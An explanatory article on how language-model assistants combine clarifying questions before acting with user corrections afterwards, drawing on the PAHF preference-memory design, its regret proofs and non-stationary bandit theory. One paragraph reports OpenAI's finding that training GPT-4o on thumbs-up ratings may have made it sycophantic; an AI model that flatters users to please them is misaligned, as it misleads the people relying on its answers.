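# Asking before acting and learning after acting: how language-model assistants combine clarification and correction

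## What does it mean to ask before acting or to learn after acting?

Assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, can now shop, send messages and handle files for their users. To do this well, an assistant has to act on what its user wants, but users seldom spell that out in full. The assistant can ask a question before it acts, or act on its best guess and learn from how the user responds to the result. Research on personalized assistants covers both approaches and how one assistant can combine them.

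*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the combination with an imaginary user, Kate. On the first day, the assistant has no record of what Kate likes, so it asks before fetching a drink, and she answers Coke. On the second day, Kate is sleepy. The assistant brings Coke again, and she tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day, the assistant serves tea based on its stored record, but Kate's preference has changed to coffee, so she corrects it again.

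The question on the first day and Kate's answer belong to the *clarification channel*, which consists of the questions an assistant asks before it acts and the user's answers. Her remarks on the next two days belong to the *correction channel*, which consists of what the user says or does about an action after seeing it and how the assistant uses that response. (Liang and colleagues call these "pre-action" and "post-action" feedback.) If Kate had put the Coke back and made herself tea without a word, an attentive assistant could have learned from that too. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rate users' own edits as a particularly faithful signal of what they want. An assistant that uses both channels, as Kate's does, is a *hybrid*.

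### Agents and their memory

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, so that some of its text works as commands to run a program, place an order or send a message. The field has no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines one as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". This definition fits Kate's assistant well enough.

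Xu and colleagues formally describe an agent as working in a cycle. At each step, the outside world has a state, *s*, which includes the user's request and the output of the last tool, and the agent has an internal state, *h*, which holds what it has accumulated so far. The agent picks an action *a* according to a policy, π(a | s, h), a rule that gives the probability of each action given those states. The world changes, the agent updates its internal state, and it picks again. A personalized agent adds a representation *p* of one user's preferences, so the policy becomes π(a | s, h, p). The same request can then lead to Coke for Kate and herbal tea for her neighbour.

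Developers could put that representation inside the model, for example in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But parameters are hard to update for one person, and doing so often means retraining. A *preference memory* is more flexible. It is a lasting store of notes about one user, which the assistant reads before acting and updates from answers and corrections. A note can be as simple as "Kate's favourite drink is Coke". When Kate makes a request, the software searches her store for relevant notes and gives them to the model along with the request. The model can stay exactly the same from the first day to the third while her store of notes grows.

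This is why an answer or a correction can be worth more than the task that prompted it. The answer "Coke" lets the assistant fetch the right drink now, and once the assistant has written it down, it can handle many later requests without asking again. Without a store, the assistant would ask Kate the same question every morning, and her remark about tea would correct only one cup.

How much a note helps later depends on how broadly the assistant writes it. Kate's answer about this morning's drink is better evidence of what she wants this morning than of her general taste, but the assistant has to generalize from it if the note is to be useful tomorrow. Some answers do not support any generalization. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, describe a memory in which every note includes its evidence and scope. One of their examples is an oat-milk order that the user meant for a single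 delivery. The assistant needs the exact quantity to fill that order, but it should not add oat milk to every later basket.

### Ambiguity, drift and context

Kate's assistant was missing something on each of the three days, but the gap was of a different kind each time.

On the first day, the problem was *ambiguity*. A request is ambiguous when the assistant's information leaves more than one action plausible, so even its best guess has a substantial chance of being wrong. Formally, Liang and colleagues call a round (one request and the action that follows) ambiguous if the best possible decision-maker, given everything the assistant has seen so far, would still err with probability at least ε₀, a fixed number greater than zero. For example, if the counter holds Coke, tea and coffee and the assistant has no reason to favour any of them, its best guess will be wrong two times in three.

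Whether a request is ambiguous in this sense depends on what the assistant knows as well as on the wording. "Bring me my favourite drink" is ambiguous on the first day, but not once the assistant has a reliable note of what that drink is. A request can be ambiguous whether or not the assistant notices, and the assistant may guess instead of asking.

On the third day the trouble was *preference drift*, a change in what the user wants that makes stored information out of date. The note about tea was right when the assistant wrote it, but Kate's preference had since changed. The assistant was now *confidently wrong*, meaning that it acted on an outdated belief without detecting any uncertainty. "Confidently" describes the system's behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. The note matched the request and pointed to one drink, so nothing in the assistant's procedure called for a question.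 A note saves Kate from being asked again, but for the same reason it stops the assistant from asking when a question would have helped.

The second day is harder to classify because Kate had not changed her mind. Presumably she already preferred tea when sleepy on the day she answered "Coke", and the assistant mistook part of her taste for the whole. Her preference was *context-dependent*, meaning that it varied with her situation, as preferences also do with the time of day or the place. From the assistant's side, the mistake resembles drift, since a stored note looks sufficient and the assistant doesn't ask, so Liang and colleagues count it as another way of being confidently wrong.

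After drift, however, the assistant should replace the old note because it is no longer true, while after a mistake about context it should keep the old note and add a condition. If the assistant had replaced Coke with tea in its note on the second day, Kate would have got tea when she was wide awake.

Kate made this easy by saying "when I am sleepy". People often leave out the condition, and then the same remark fits either reading. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on how agents can tell a real change of preference from a planted one, describes a user on record as wanting detailed technical explanations. In week six, a sentence appears saying that this user wants short summaries without code. The user's preference may have changed, or the user may want brevity in standups (a software team's short daily meetings) and depth in design reviews.

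An assistant could try to settle such cases from the phrasing. The hybrid that Liang and colleagues built checks for expressions such as "no longer like", and it treats "I like X when tired" as an addition to what the assistant already has. But the phrasing can be ambiguous. If Kate says on the third day that she wants coffee now, coffee may have replaced only tea for sleepy days, or it may have replaced Coke as well. The assistant might do best to follow her correction by asking which she means.

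A user can also withdraw a preference without replacing it, so Lu and colleagues mark each note as active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. A retracted note may still be true, since someone who tells an assistant to stop mentioning that they like spicy food may still like it.

So questions mainly deal with ambiguity and corrections mainly deal with drift, but either can deal with both. On the first day, the assistant could have guessed tea and waited for Kate to object. On the third, it could have asked "Tea again?" and caught the change in time, though it had no particular reason to ask.

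### What each channel costs

An assistant that asks before acting takes up the user's attention every time it asks, even when its guess would have been right. If it acts first, the user has to correct it only when it guessed wrong, but by then the mistake has already happened.

If the assistant asks Kate "Tea again?" every day and she changes her usual drink once a year, it learns of the change on the day it happens but interrupts her about 364 times for nothing. If it never asks, she gets one wrong drink and has to say so. Most people would prefer the one wrong drink, but many would put up with the questions if the assistant were making a bank transfer instead. Whether to ask depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how the harm of a mistake compares with the nuisance of an interruption.

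In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the nuisance of being asked separately from task success, because an agent can complete a task correctly and still ask repeated questions or seek confirmations the user did not need. They also point out that people differ over when they want to be consulted, and that one person's wishes vary. Someone may let an assistant act alone at work but insist on approving any message to family. The same person may start demanding approval more widely after the assistant sends something too early. Preferences about being asked therefore depend on context and change over time, as preferences about drinks do, and the assistant has to learn both. Liang and colleagues used a blunter way to limit the nuisance, allowing at most one clarification question per ambiguous task.

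Correcting an assistant can take effort, because users can only correct mistakes they notice. Kate notices easily when the drink is in her hand, but a user who has delegated a long task may have to search the results for mistakes, even when there are none. Some mistakes also can't be fixed by the time anyone notices them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from agents on its public interface looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For these few actions, learning afterwards helps least with the task at hand.

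Both channels appear in ordinary use. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why work stopped in 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions from Claude Code, its programming agent. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to seek approval before acting (11%). Some stops were unrelated to preferences, including 21% for diagnostic information or test results and 12% for missing passwords or other access. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 5% of cases they interrupted to change the requirements mid-task, which is the category closest to drift. The percentages give only a rough picture, because a model did the sorting and the data come from one product.

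### Error messages and pooled ratings

Two other kinds of feedback that reach an assistant or its developers after an action are easy to confuse with a user's correction.

After acting, an assistant can learn from an error message. Suppose the assistant orders Kate's coffee from a shop and enters the delivery date in a format that the shop's software rejects. The software returns an error, and the assistant fixes the date and tries again. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a change to a standard for connecting language models to tools, sends such errors to the model so that it can correct itself without human help. The assistant can learn from an error that an action failed and perhaps why, but not whether Kate wanted coffee. Bringing Coke to a sleepy Kate produces no error, even if she wanted coffee, because every step of the delivery worked.

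The other is feedback that a developer pools to retrain a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, according to its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it also used those ratings as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, is that this change, together with others, may have helped make the model sycophantic, or too eager to please.

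Training of this sort combines many people's reactions and alters the one model they share. The best-known method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a name easily confused with the title of the paper that Kate comes from. Kate's correction changes only a note in her own store, and it can take effect at her next request. It also includes what she would have preferred, which a thumbs-down does not. If a developer added her remark to the common pool instead, it might nudge the model towards serving tea to sleepy people in general, even though many of them want coffee.

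## How does an assistant that uses both channels work?

Kate's assistant follows a design that Liang and colleagues call Personalized Agents from Human Feedback, or PAHF. It combines an off-the-shelf language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) with a preference memory. The rest of the system consists of prompts (written instructions to the model) and software that stores and finds the notes. Liang and colleagues kept the memory simple so that it would not complicate their study of the two channels. They also published the prompts, whose wording determines much of the assistant's behaviour.

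PAHF has a version for each of two simulated settings. In one, a robot fetches objects and puts them away around a home or office. In the other, an assistant shops for products such as televisions and headphones. Both versions choose from four options, and the shopper's fourth option is always to buy nothing.

### One round, step by step

Round t begins with a request, Iₜ. The assistant also receives an observation, Oₜ, such as a list of the drinks on the counter. It can't access the user's actual preferences, M∗ₜ, and has only its preference memory, M̂ₜ, where the hat marks an estimate.

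The software first searches the memory for notes related to the request and the scene:

mₜ = Retrieve(M̂ₜ, Iₜ, Oₜ)

The result, mₜ, is a short ranked list of notes. The model then summarizes what matters for the task. In one of the prompt's examples, Kate wants the container from her usual drink thrown away. The search returns three notes: she usually drinks canned soda, she recycles whenever possible, and she never composts drink containers. The model condenses these into one sentence about canned soda and recycling. If no notes are relevant, it writes a stock phrase to indicate this.

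Next, the model reads the request, the scene, the distilled notes and the four options. It writes a short passage of reasoning, then either the letter of an option or the words "Ask human". If it asks, the question is qₜ and the user's answer is fₜᵖʳᵉ, with f for feedback. The answer goes into memory before the assistant acts:

M̂′ₜ = Fᵖʳᵉ(M̂ₜ, Iₜ, Oₜ, mₜ, qₜ, fₜᵖʳᵉ)

Fᵖʳᵉ is the procedure for updating memory from an answer, and the prime on M̂′ₜ marks the updated memory. The assistant then picks its action, aₜ:

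aₜ = π_act(Iₜ, Oₜ, mₜ, qₜ, fₜᵖʳᵉ)

Here π_act is the policy for choosing actions, in practice the language model and its prompt. The updated memory M̂′ₜ is not an input. The model already receives the user's answer directly, so the new note only matters in later rounds. If the assistant didn't ask anything, qₜ and fₜᵖʳᵉ are empty and M̂′ₜ equals M̂ₜ.

Finally, the user sees the result and may respond with a correction, fₜᵖᵒˢᵗ. A second procedure, Fᵖᵒˢᵗ, produces the memory for the next round:

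M̂ₜ₊₁ = Fᵖᵒˢᵗ(M̂′ₜ, Iₜ, mₜ, qₜ, fₜᵖʳᵉ, aₜ, fₜᵖᵒˢᵗ)

The update takes the action as an input because a remark like "not that one" makes sense only alongside what the assistant did. It starts from M̂′ₜ, so a correction can also revise an answer from earlier in the same round. If the user says nothing, or only "Thank you", the memory stays the same. PAHF therefore learns nothing from a success, and it stores a note that has led to fifty correct drinks the same way as one added yesterday.

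### How the memory finds and changes notes

The memory stores each note with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. To search, the software computes an embedding for the request and the scene and returns the *k* closest entries, where *k* is small. Each user has a separate store, so Kate's notes can't turn up in her neighbour's searches. The ranking depends only on closeness of meaning, so an outdated note about Kate's favourite drink can rank as high as a current one.

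Writing to the store takes more steps, which are the same for answers and corrections. A language model first judges whether the feedback contains any personalized information, replying with a single "Yes" or "No". If the reply is "No", the software discards the feedback. If it is "Yes", a model summarizes the feedback as a note, and the software looks for the most similar existing note. If the similarity is above a threshold, τ (tau), a model combines the two notes into one text that replaces the old note. If it is below τ, the software adds the new note as a separate entry.

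Suppose τ were 0.8 and Kate's store held only the note about Coke. A note that she keeps her cups on the top shelf might score 0.4 against it and become a second entry. A note that she prefers tea when sleepy might score 0.85, and the model would then have to write one text covering both drinks. (These numbers are invented, since Liang and colleagues don't report the value they used.)

A similarity score can show that two notes concern the same subject, but it does not reliably show how they relate. "Kate now prefers coffee" replaces the note about Coke, while "Kate prefers tea when sleepy" qualifies it, yet both would probably score high. If the threshold τ is too high, the remark about coffee becomes a separate entry, and the next search may return two favourite drinks. If τ is too low, the model has to combine unrelated preferences in one note.

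Once the software has chosen to merge, the model has to work out from the wording how the new information relates to the old. The merging prompt instructs it to write one summary that incorporates both without redundancy, which suits an exception better than a replacement. The paper doesn't explain how PAHF's check for phrases such as "no longer like" affects the merge.

### How a prompt decides when to ask

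The loop's formal aim is to minimize the number of wrong actions, which is the sum of the loss Lₜ over all rounds. Lₜ is 1 if the action aₜ differs from a∗ₜ, the best action given the user's actual preferences, and 0 otherwise. Questions add nothing to this sum, so by this measure alone an assistant could ask as often as allowed. In PAHF, the prompt restrains it from doing so.

The formal definition of ambiguity involves a probability of error, but PAHF never calculates one. Instead, the model follows written instructions and examples, and these don't fully agree. The robot's prompt lists situations in which the model "MUST ask for clarification". One is any task that involves subjective preferences, which the model should recognize from words such as "favorite", "best", "my" and "like". If the model followed this rule literally, it would question Kate every time she asked for her favourite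 drink, even if she had answered the day before.

The examples in the same prompt call for different behaviour. In one, a user named Sam asks for a favourite drink, the memory has no relevant note, and the assistant asks which drink it is. In another, the memory has a note that Sam's favourite is Coke, and the assistant picks up the Coke without asking. The prompt also limits questions to cases where the model cannot determine the right option because of ambiguity or missing information. A model could follow either the strict rule or the examples, and in the transcripts that Liang and colleagues print, it follows the examples.

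A matching note stops the assistant from asking questions because the prompt includes no instruction to consider whether the note might be out of date. When Liang and colleagues changed their users' preferences partway through the experiment, the question-only version rarely asked anything, even though it was systematically wrong.

In the shopping version, the assistant skips questions about any feature its memory already has a note on. Liam wants a television, and the memory has a note on his preferred screen but none on his preferred software platform. The assistant asks about the platform, which uses up the one question it may ask per purchase. If Liam had also changed his mind about screens, the assistant would have relied on the outdated note and bought the wrong television, even though its question about the platform was sensible.

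### Avery's herbal tea

The paper's transcripts give an example with Avery, a simulated user played by a language model. Avery asks three versions of the assistant for a favourite drink on four occasions. Avery's favourite is herbal tea for the first two and coffee for the last two. The second and fourth requests are tests, in which the assistants can use only their notes.

| Request | Hybrid | Question-only | Correction-only |
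|---|---|---|---|
| First: herbal tea, no notes yet | Asks, then picks herbal tea | Asks, then picks herbal tea | Guesses coffee, and Avery corrects it |
| Second: herbal tea | Picks herbal tea | Picks herbal tea | Picks herbal tea |
| Third: now coffee | Picks herbal tea, and Avery corrects it | Picks herbal tea | Picks herbal tea, and Avery corrects it |
| Fourth: coffee | Picks coffee | Picks herbal tea | Picks coffee |

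The hybrid behaves differently from the correction-only assistant only on the first request. The correction-only assistant had no notes to consult, so it chose coffee because it is a popular choice, and Avery had to tell it to bring herbal tea. The hybrid asked first, so Avery still had to name herbal tea but didn't get the wrong drink.

On the third request, all three assistants make the same mistake. The hybrid can ask, but it doesn't think it needs to because it has a note about herbal tea. Its clarification channel fails in the same way as the question-only assistant's. Avery's correction then changes the hybrid's note, but the question-only assistant can't learn from the mistake and picks herbal tea again on the fourth request.

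Avery makes corrections easy for the hybrid to use by mentioning the old preference, explaining that it has changed and naming the new one. A real user might just say "coffee, please", leaving the assistant to work out whether that was a new favourite or a one-time request.

The notes also change in less obvious ways. By the second request, the hybrid is working from a note that herbal tea is Avery's favourite *morning* drink, although neither Avery's request nor the answer mentioned the morning. Each simulated user went through 30 scenarios per phase and the transcripts show only one, so the word may have come from another task. The assistant picks herbal tea without knowing what time it is. After Avery's correction, it works from the information that the favourite is now coffee, with no mention of mornings.

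Similarly, the correction-only assistant has learned that Avery prefers iced tea when thirsty, but that exception is missing from the information it receives on the fourth request. The merge may have deleted it, or the model may have left it out when distilling the notes. Losing the exception could be correct, because Avery had just claimed to have "completely flipped" their preferences. But if only Avery's favourite drink had changed, the assistant might now serve coffee when Avery is thirsty.

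### Where the loop can fail

A search can return the wrong note. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, tested four memory systems, none of them PAHF, for such failures. In one example, a user mentions in separate conversations that they wear a fedora to dress up, a beanie on cold days and a bucket hat on sunny weekends. The user then asks which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather, and a good answer needs all three notes. On tests like this, most of the systems failed to retrieve all the relevant notes.

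In PAHF, if the software misses every relevant note, the assistant asks Kate something she has already answered, which is annoying but fairly harmless. It is worse if the software finds the note about Coke but misses a separate note that she wants tea when she is sleepy. The assistant then has a matching note, so it brings a sleepy Kate a Coke without asking.

PAHF can also store a temporary wish as a permanent preference. If Kate asks for soup because she has a cold, her remark is personal, and the judging prompt doesn't require the model to consider how long the preference will last. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark for how memory affects the variety of a model's responses, filters memories more strictly. It keeps only clear and stable preferences and rejects those that merely record a passing mood, a physical state or a one-off request. An assistant would need to apply such a filter carefully,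 since "I prefer tea when I am sleepy" mentions a passing state but expresses a lasting preference.

Users can also mention personal details that don't reflect their own taste. Lu and colleagues tested their memory system with pairs of histories that were identical except for one detail, such as whether the user bought something for themselves or as a gift. If the assistant records only "bought jasmine tea", it may later serve the user a tea they bought for someone else. Users also make mistakes when they answer or correct an assistant. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF does only basic filtering and has no specific way to handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

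Merging can turn an exception into a general rule, or drop it altogether. Garg and colleagues tested this with facts that hold only under some condition. They told one system that a character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The notes it later retrieved included the automatons and his bursts of motivation but not the threshold. The user then asked whether Thorne would start building at 5 out of 10. The correct answer was no, but the model said he might tinker, though he probably wouldn't start a full build. Giving the memory systems a stronger model generally didn't help. Storing conversations word for word avoided this loss but made it harder to find all the relevant facts.

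Repeated merging may add to the damage, because each rewrite starts from the previous one. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They had the model keep a store of lessons and update it after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions. By the tenth round of updates, the model solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When each update covered the whole set at once, it still solved them all. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting could remove the conditions under which a lesson applied. Lessons about puzzles differ from preferences, and a note about drinks may be rewritten far fewer times. But PAHF's merge also replaces the old text, so if a condition is lost, the assistant can't recover it from the original remark.

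Context can get lost even without much rewriting. Li and colleagues gave assistants a file-based memory for preferences about how a user wants to be treated. It raised their score for keeping up with changed preferences from 11.2% to 25.4%, but it didn't help them tell two contexts apart, so they applied preferences from one context in the other. *CAPTURE* attributes part of the difficulty to flat memories, which don't have separate operations for narrowing a preference and revising it. PAHF's notes can express a condition in words, as Avery's note about iced tea shows, but every later merge has to preserve that condition.

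The last weak point is the judge that filters feedback, which can wrongly dismiss a correction as uninformative. The formal update can use the request and the action, but the judge's prompt, as printed, contains only the feedback. If Kate says "not that one", the judge could reasonably answer "No", because those words alone contain no personal information. Short remarks can pass the filter, since Avery's "Herbal tea, please" evidently became a note. Liang and colleagues give no error rate for the judge. Its mistakes are harder to recover from than a bad search or a bad merge, which the user's next correction can fix. If the judge dismisses the correction, the old note stays and Kate gets the same wrong drink the next time she asks.

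## Why does each channel fix a different kind of error?

To support their design, Liang and colleagues prove that an assistant that receives no corrections keeps making mistakes after a user's preferences change, and that one that asks no questions keeps making mistakes on ambiguous requests. An assistant with both channels makes few mistakes of either kind. The argument concerns an idealized assistant that never misses a note when searching or garbles one when merging. How much the proofs establish depends mostly on their assumptions about the user.

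### The model

The assistant handles T requests, one per round. It loses one unit for each wrong action and nothing for asking a question. The user's preferences stay fixed except for at most K sudden switches. A fraction γ of the rounds are ambiguous, meaning even the best guess would be wrong with probability at least ε₀. On those rounds the assistant may ask up to k questions, each with m possible answers. The user corrects the assistant after a wrong action.

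As a running example, suppose Kate makes T = 1,000 requests and her preferences switch K = 5 times. One request in five is ambiguous (γ = 0.2), which makes 200 ambiguous rounds, and each question has m = 4 possible answers.

Liang and colleagues measure the assistant by its *regret*, the extra loss it accumulates compared with an assistant that always knows the user's current preferences. In this model, an assistant with that knowledge would never be wrong, so regret is the number of wrong actions. They state their results as orders of growth, where O(K) means at most some constant times K and Ω(T) means at least some constant times T. The numerical bounds below set those constants to 1, so they show how the formula behaves but don't predict how many mistakes a real assistant would make.

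### Errors without corrections

Liang and colleagues prove in their first proposition that an assistant that ignores corrections makes Ω(T) errors when the user's preferences switch at least once and the user's requests never look ambiguous.

An example with one switch between two drinks is enough. Kate wants tea until round τ and coffee from then on, where τ is picked at random from 1 to T. Her requests and the counter look the same throughout. The assistant sees no ambiguity, so it asks nothing, and it ignores what she says after it serves each drink. Nothing it uses depends on τ, so its choice of drinks doesn't depend on τ either.

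In round t, the switch has already happened with probability t/T, which makes tea wrong. Otherwise coffee is wrong, with probability (T − t)/T. Whichever the assistant picks, its chance of error is at least the smaller of these two probabilities. Adding these minimums over all the rounds shows that the assistant makes at least ⌊T²/4⌋/T errors on average, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is about T/4, or 250 errors in 1,000 rounds.

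Even an estimate of 250 errors is optimistic. To make so few, the assistant would have to serve tea for the first half of the period and then switch to coffee, with no evidence that anything had happened. If it followed its note about tea the whole time, it would make about 500 errors on average.

When Kate can correct the assistant, she objects the first time she gets tea when she wants coffee. The assistant updates its note and makes no further errors until her next switch. It therefore makes at most K errors, or five in the running example, and this number doesn't grow with T.

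### Errors without questions

The second proposition assumes that preferences never change but a fraction γ of rounds are ambiguous. An assistant that acts without asking has at least an ε₀ chance of error on each ambiguous round, so its expected number of errors over T rounds is at least ε₀γT. If ε₀ were 0.5, this lower bound would be 100 errors in Kate's 1,000 requests. This half of the proof follows almost directly from the definition of ambiguity.

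The other half is about how much questions help. Let q be the probability, given what the assistant knows, that Kate's preferences make its action wrong. Liang and colleagues assume that the assistant can always find a "balanced" question, one where any answer cuts q to at most q/m. After k such questions, the probability is at most q/mᵏ, which is at most m⁻ᵏ because q is at most 1. Over γT ambiguous rounds, the expected number of errors is at most γTm⁻ᵏ.

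### Both channels together

The theorem adds the two results. An assistant that asks on ambiguous rounds and updates its memory after the first error following each switch has an expected regret of order

K + γTm⁻ᵏ

The first term counts errors from drift and the second counts errors from ambiguity. In Kate's case the bound falls quickly at first as the assistant asks more:

| Questions per ambiguous round (k) | Bound on errors | Questions in total |
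|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205 | 0 |
| 1 | 55 | 200 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 400 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 600 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 1,000 |

The first 200 questions lower the bound by 150 errors, and the next 200 lower it by only 37.5. Liang and colleagues point out that when k is about log_m T, the bound falls to the order of K + γ, which is almost as low as it can go. In the example, that takes five questions on every ambiguous round, for a total of as many questions as requests. The assistant they built is allowed only one question per round, so it corresponds to the second row.

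The theorem makes heavy questioning look good because it assigns no penalty to questions. If each question added c_q to the assistant's loss, the total would rise by c_q·k·γT, which grows in proportion to T if γ is fixed. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) studies a related problem, in which a learner decides whether to observe the result of each choice. If the learner keeps making unnecessary observations, even a tiny fixed penalty for each one makes its total loss grow in proportion to T.

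Adding the two propositions also leaves a small gap, because the theorem counts drift errors only in unambiguous rounds and counts ambiguity errors on the assumption that the stored notes are correct. Neither count covers a purchase like Liam's, where the assistant asks about the platform but relies on an outdated note about the screen. The gap matters little if ambiguous rounds occur at random. With γ = 0.2, an average of only 0.25 ambiguous rounds would come between a switch and the next unambiguous round, where the correction would arrive. The gap would matter more if a change of preference tended to come with a run of ambiguous requests.

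### Asking on a schedule

The first proposition is about assistants that work without corrections, but in its proof they can't ask questions either. The assistant may ask only on ambiguous rounds, and the proposition assumes there are none.

That assumption fits poorly with the rest of the proof. If the switch is equally likely to come at any time, an assistant that accounted for this would become less and less sure about tea. By round 300, the chance that Kate has switched is 30%. With ε₀ set at 0.1, about 800 of the 1,000 rounds would count as ambiguous by the formal definition, and the assistant would be allowed to ask. The proof works only for an assistant that ignores the possibility of a switch. PAHF is close to this, since its prompt never tells the model to consider whether a note is out of date, but a developer could build an assistant that considers it.

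The simplest version would ask "Still tea?" every n rounds, whether or not it was uncertain. We can estimate how well this would work with a short calculation, which is our own and not from Liang and colleagues.

Let c_q be the cost of a question and c_e the cost of an error. Over T rounds the assistant asks T/n questions, which cost T·c_q/n. Each switch falls somewhere between two check-ins, and the assistant serves the wrong drink until the next one. That takes about n/2 rounds on average, so K switches cost about K·c_e·n/2. The total is

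C(n) = T·c_q/n + K·c_e·n/2

Frequent check-ins make the first term large and rare ones make the second term large. Setting the derivative to zero gives −T·c_q/n² + K·c_e/2 = 0, so the cost is lowest at

n = √(2T·c_q/(K·c_e))

At that interval the two terms are equal and the total is √(2TK·c_q·c_e).

If Kate minds a question as much as a wrong drink, the assistant should check in every 20 rounds. It then asks 50 questions and makes about 50 errors over the 1,000 rounds. If a question bothers her only a tenth as much, the best interval is about six rounds. For the single switch in Liang and colleagues' proof, if questions and errors count equally, the best interval is about 45 rounds, giving 22 questions and about 22 errors. Their lower bound for an assistant with no information about the switch was 250.

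So questions can detect drift without corrections, but they do it inefficiently. The burden of the best schedule grows with the square root of T, while five prompt corrections limit the damage to five errors however long the stable periods last. Leaving aside the effort of correcting, scheduled questions are better than waiting for a complaint only when an error is more than T/K times as bad as a question. For Kate, T/K is 200, so the schedule isn't worthwhile for drinks but might be for bank transfers.

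The calculation also assumes that Kate has one preference to check. Each simulated user in PAHF's household setting has preferences in nine categories, including drinks, snacks and storage. If these change independently, asking "Still tea?" will not reveal that Kate now wants her cups on a lower shelf, so the assistant has to ask about each category separately. One question is enough to detect the change if all her preferences change together.

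### The same trade-off in bandit problems

Mathematicians have studied this trade-off in *multi-armed bandit* problems. A player chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. In a non-stationary bandit problem, the payoffs also change over time.

Upper confidence bound (UCB), a common strategy, estimates each option's payoff, adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the option with the highest total. As its estimates improve, it tries the options that look worse less and less often. This works well when payoffs are stable, but UCB can be slow to detect that a neglected option has become the best. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that any strategy that explores this rarely will take a long time to detect some changes. Its regret over T rounds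 can then reach the order of T/log T, which is almost proportional to T. They also proved that no strategy can guarantee regret below the order of √T when abrupt changes are possible.

Old evidence can also cause delay. In one of Garivier and Moulines' simulations, the third of three options paid off 40% of the time, rose to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back to 40% at round 5,000. UCB reacted quickly to the rise because it had tried that option too rarely to be sure of it. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first option, which paid off 50% of the time, because 2,000 rounds of good results kept the third option's average high despite the new, disappointing payoffs. A correction in words can avoid this delay, because an assistant told "I prefer coffee now" can replace its note at once, however often the user chose tea before.

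One remedy is forced exploration, in which the player tries every option at regular intervals, regardless of its estimated payoff. A scheduled check-in serves the same purpose for an assistant. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018) combines UCB with forced exploration and a simple test for change. The test compares an option's recent payoffs with its slightly older ones. If they differ enough, the algorithm discards what it has learned and starts again.

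Suppose their algorithm spends a fraction p of its T rounds on forced exploration. Their bound then includes a loss of pT for those rounds and, for each change, a detection delay proportional to 1/p. With p = 1/n, these are the two terms of the check-in formula. The best p grows with the square root of the number of changes per round, as does the best frequency of check-ins.

*Piecewise-stationary Bandit Problems with Side Observations* (Yu and Mannor, 2009) studies a setting closer still to an assistant that asks questions. In one example, a vendor offers each customer a price and can afterwards ask whether a different price would have changed the outcome. With T queries in total, regret grows only with the number of changes, the number of options and log T. Without queries, it is at least of order √T. The paper then puts a price on each query and works out how many to make per round. Apart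 from the number of options and a logarithmic factor, this number depends on √(changes/(T × query price)), the same relationship as in the check-in formula.

PAHF's bound for drift is far below the lower bound for an ordinary bandit problem. According to *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025), Zhou and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √(options × stable periods × rounds). With four options, six stable periods and 1,000 rounds, that formula gives about 155, while PAHF's drift term gives 5.

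The gap comes from the feedback each learner receives. A bandit player receives a noisy payoff and must try other options to find out whether they are better. In PAHF's model, the user notices every error, objects immediately and names the right action. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) divides the regret of change-detecting algorithms into regret from the delay before detection, from forced exploration and from the ordinary learner's mistakes. In PAHF's model, the delay is a single error and forced exploration adds no regret, because the user monitors for errors.

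Users might be less likely to correct the assistant when a change makes another option better without making the usual choice bad. If Kate still likes tea but would now enjoy coffee more, she may drink the tea and say nothing. PAHF's model excludes this case because every action in it is either right or wrong. In bandit problems, this case is the main reason for forced exploration, and for an assistant it would be a reason to ask now and then even when nobody complains.

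### When the assistant doesn't know how often preferences change

The formula for n depends on K, which an assistant would rarely know in advance. Bandit researchers have faced the same problem. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) explains that algorithms with forced exploration usually set how much to explore based on the length of the period and the number of changes.

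Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* by counting the changes their algorithm has detected so far. The algorithm explores rarely at first and more often after each restart. An assistant could similarly ask Kate "Still tea?" every few months, then ask more often each time it finds she has changed her mind. For many kinds of bandit problem, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that the algorithm achieves regret of order √(changes × T), ignoring logarithmic factors, without being told how many changes to expect.

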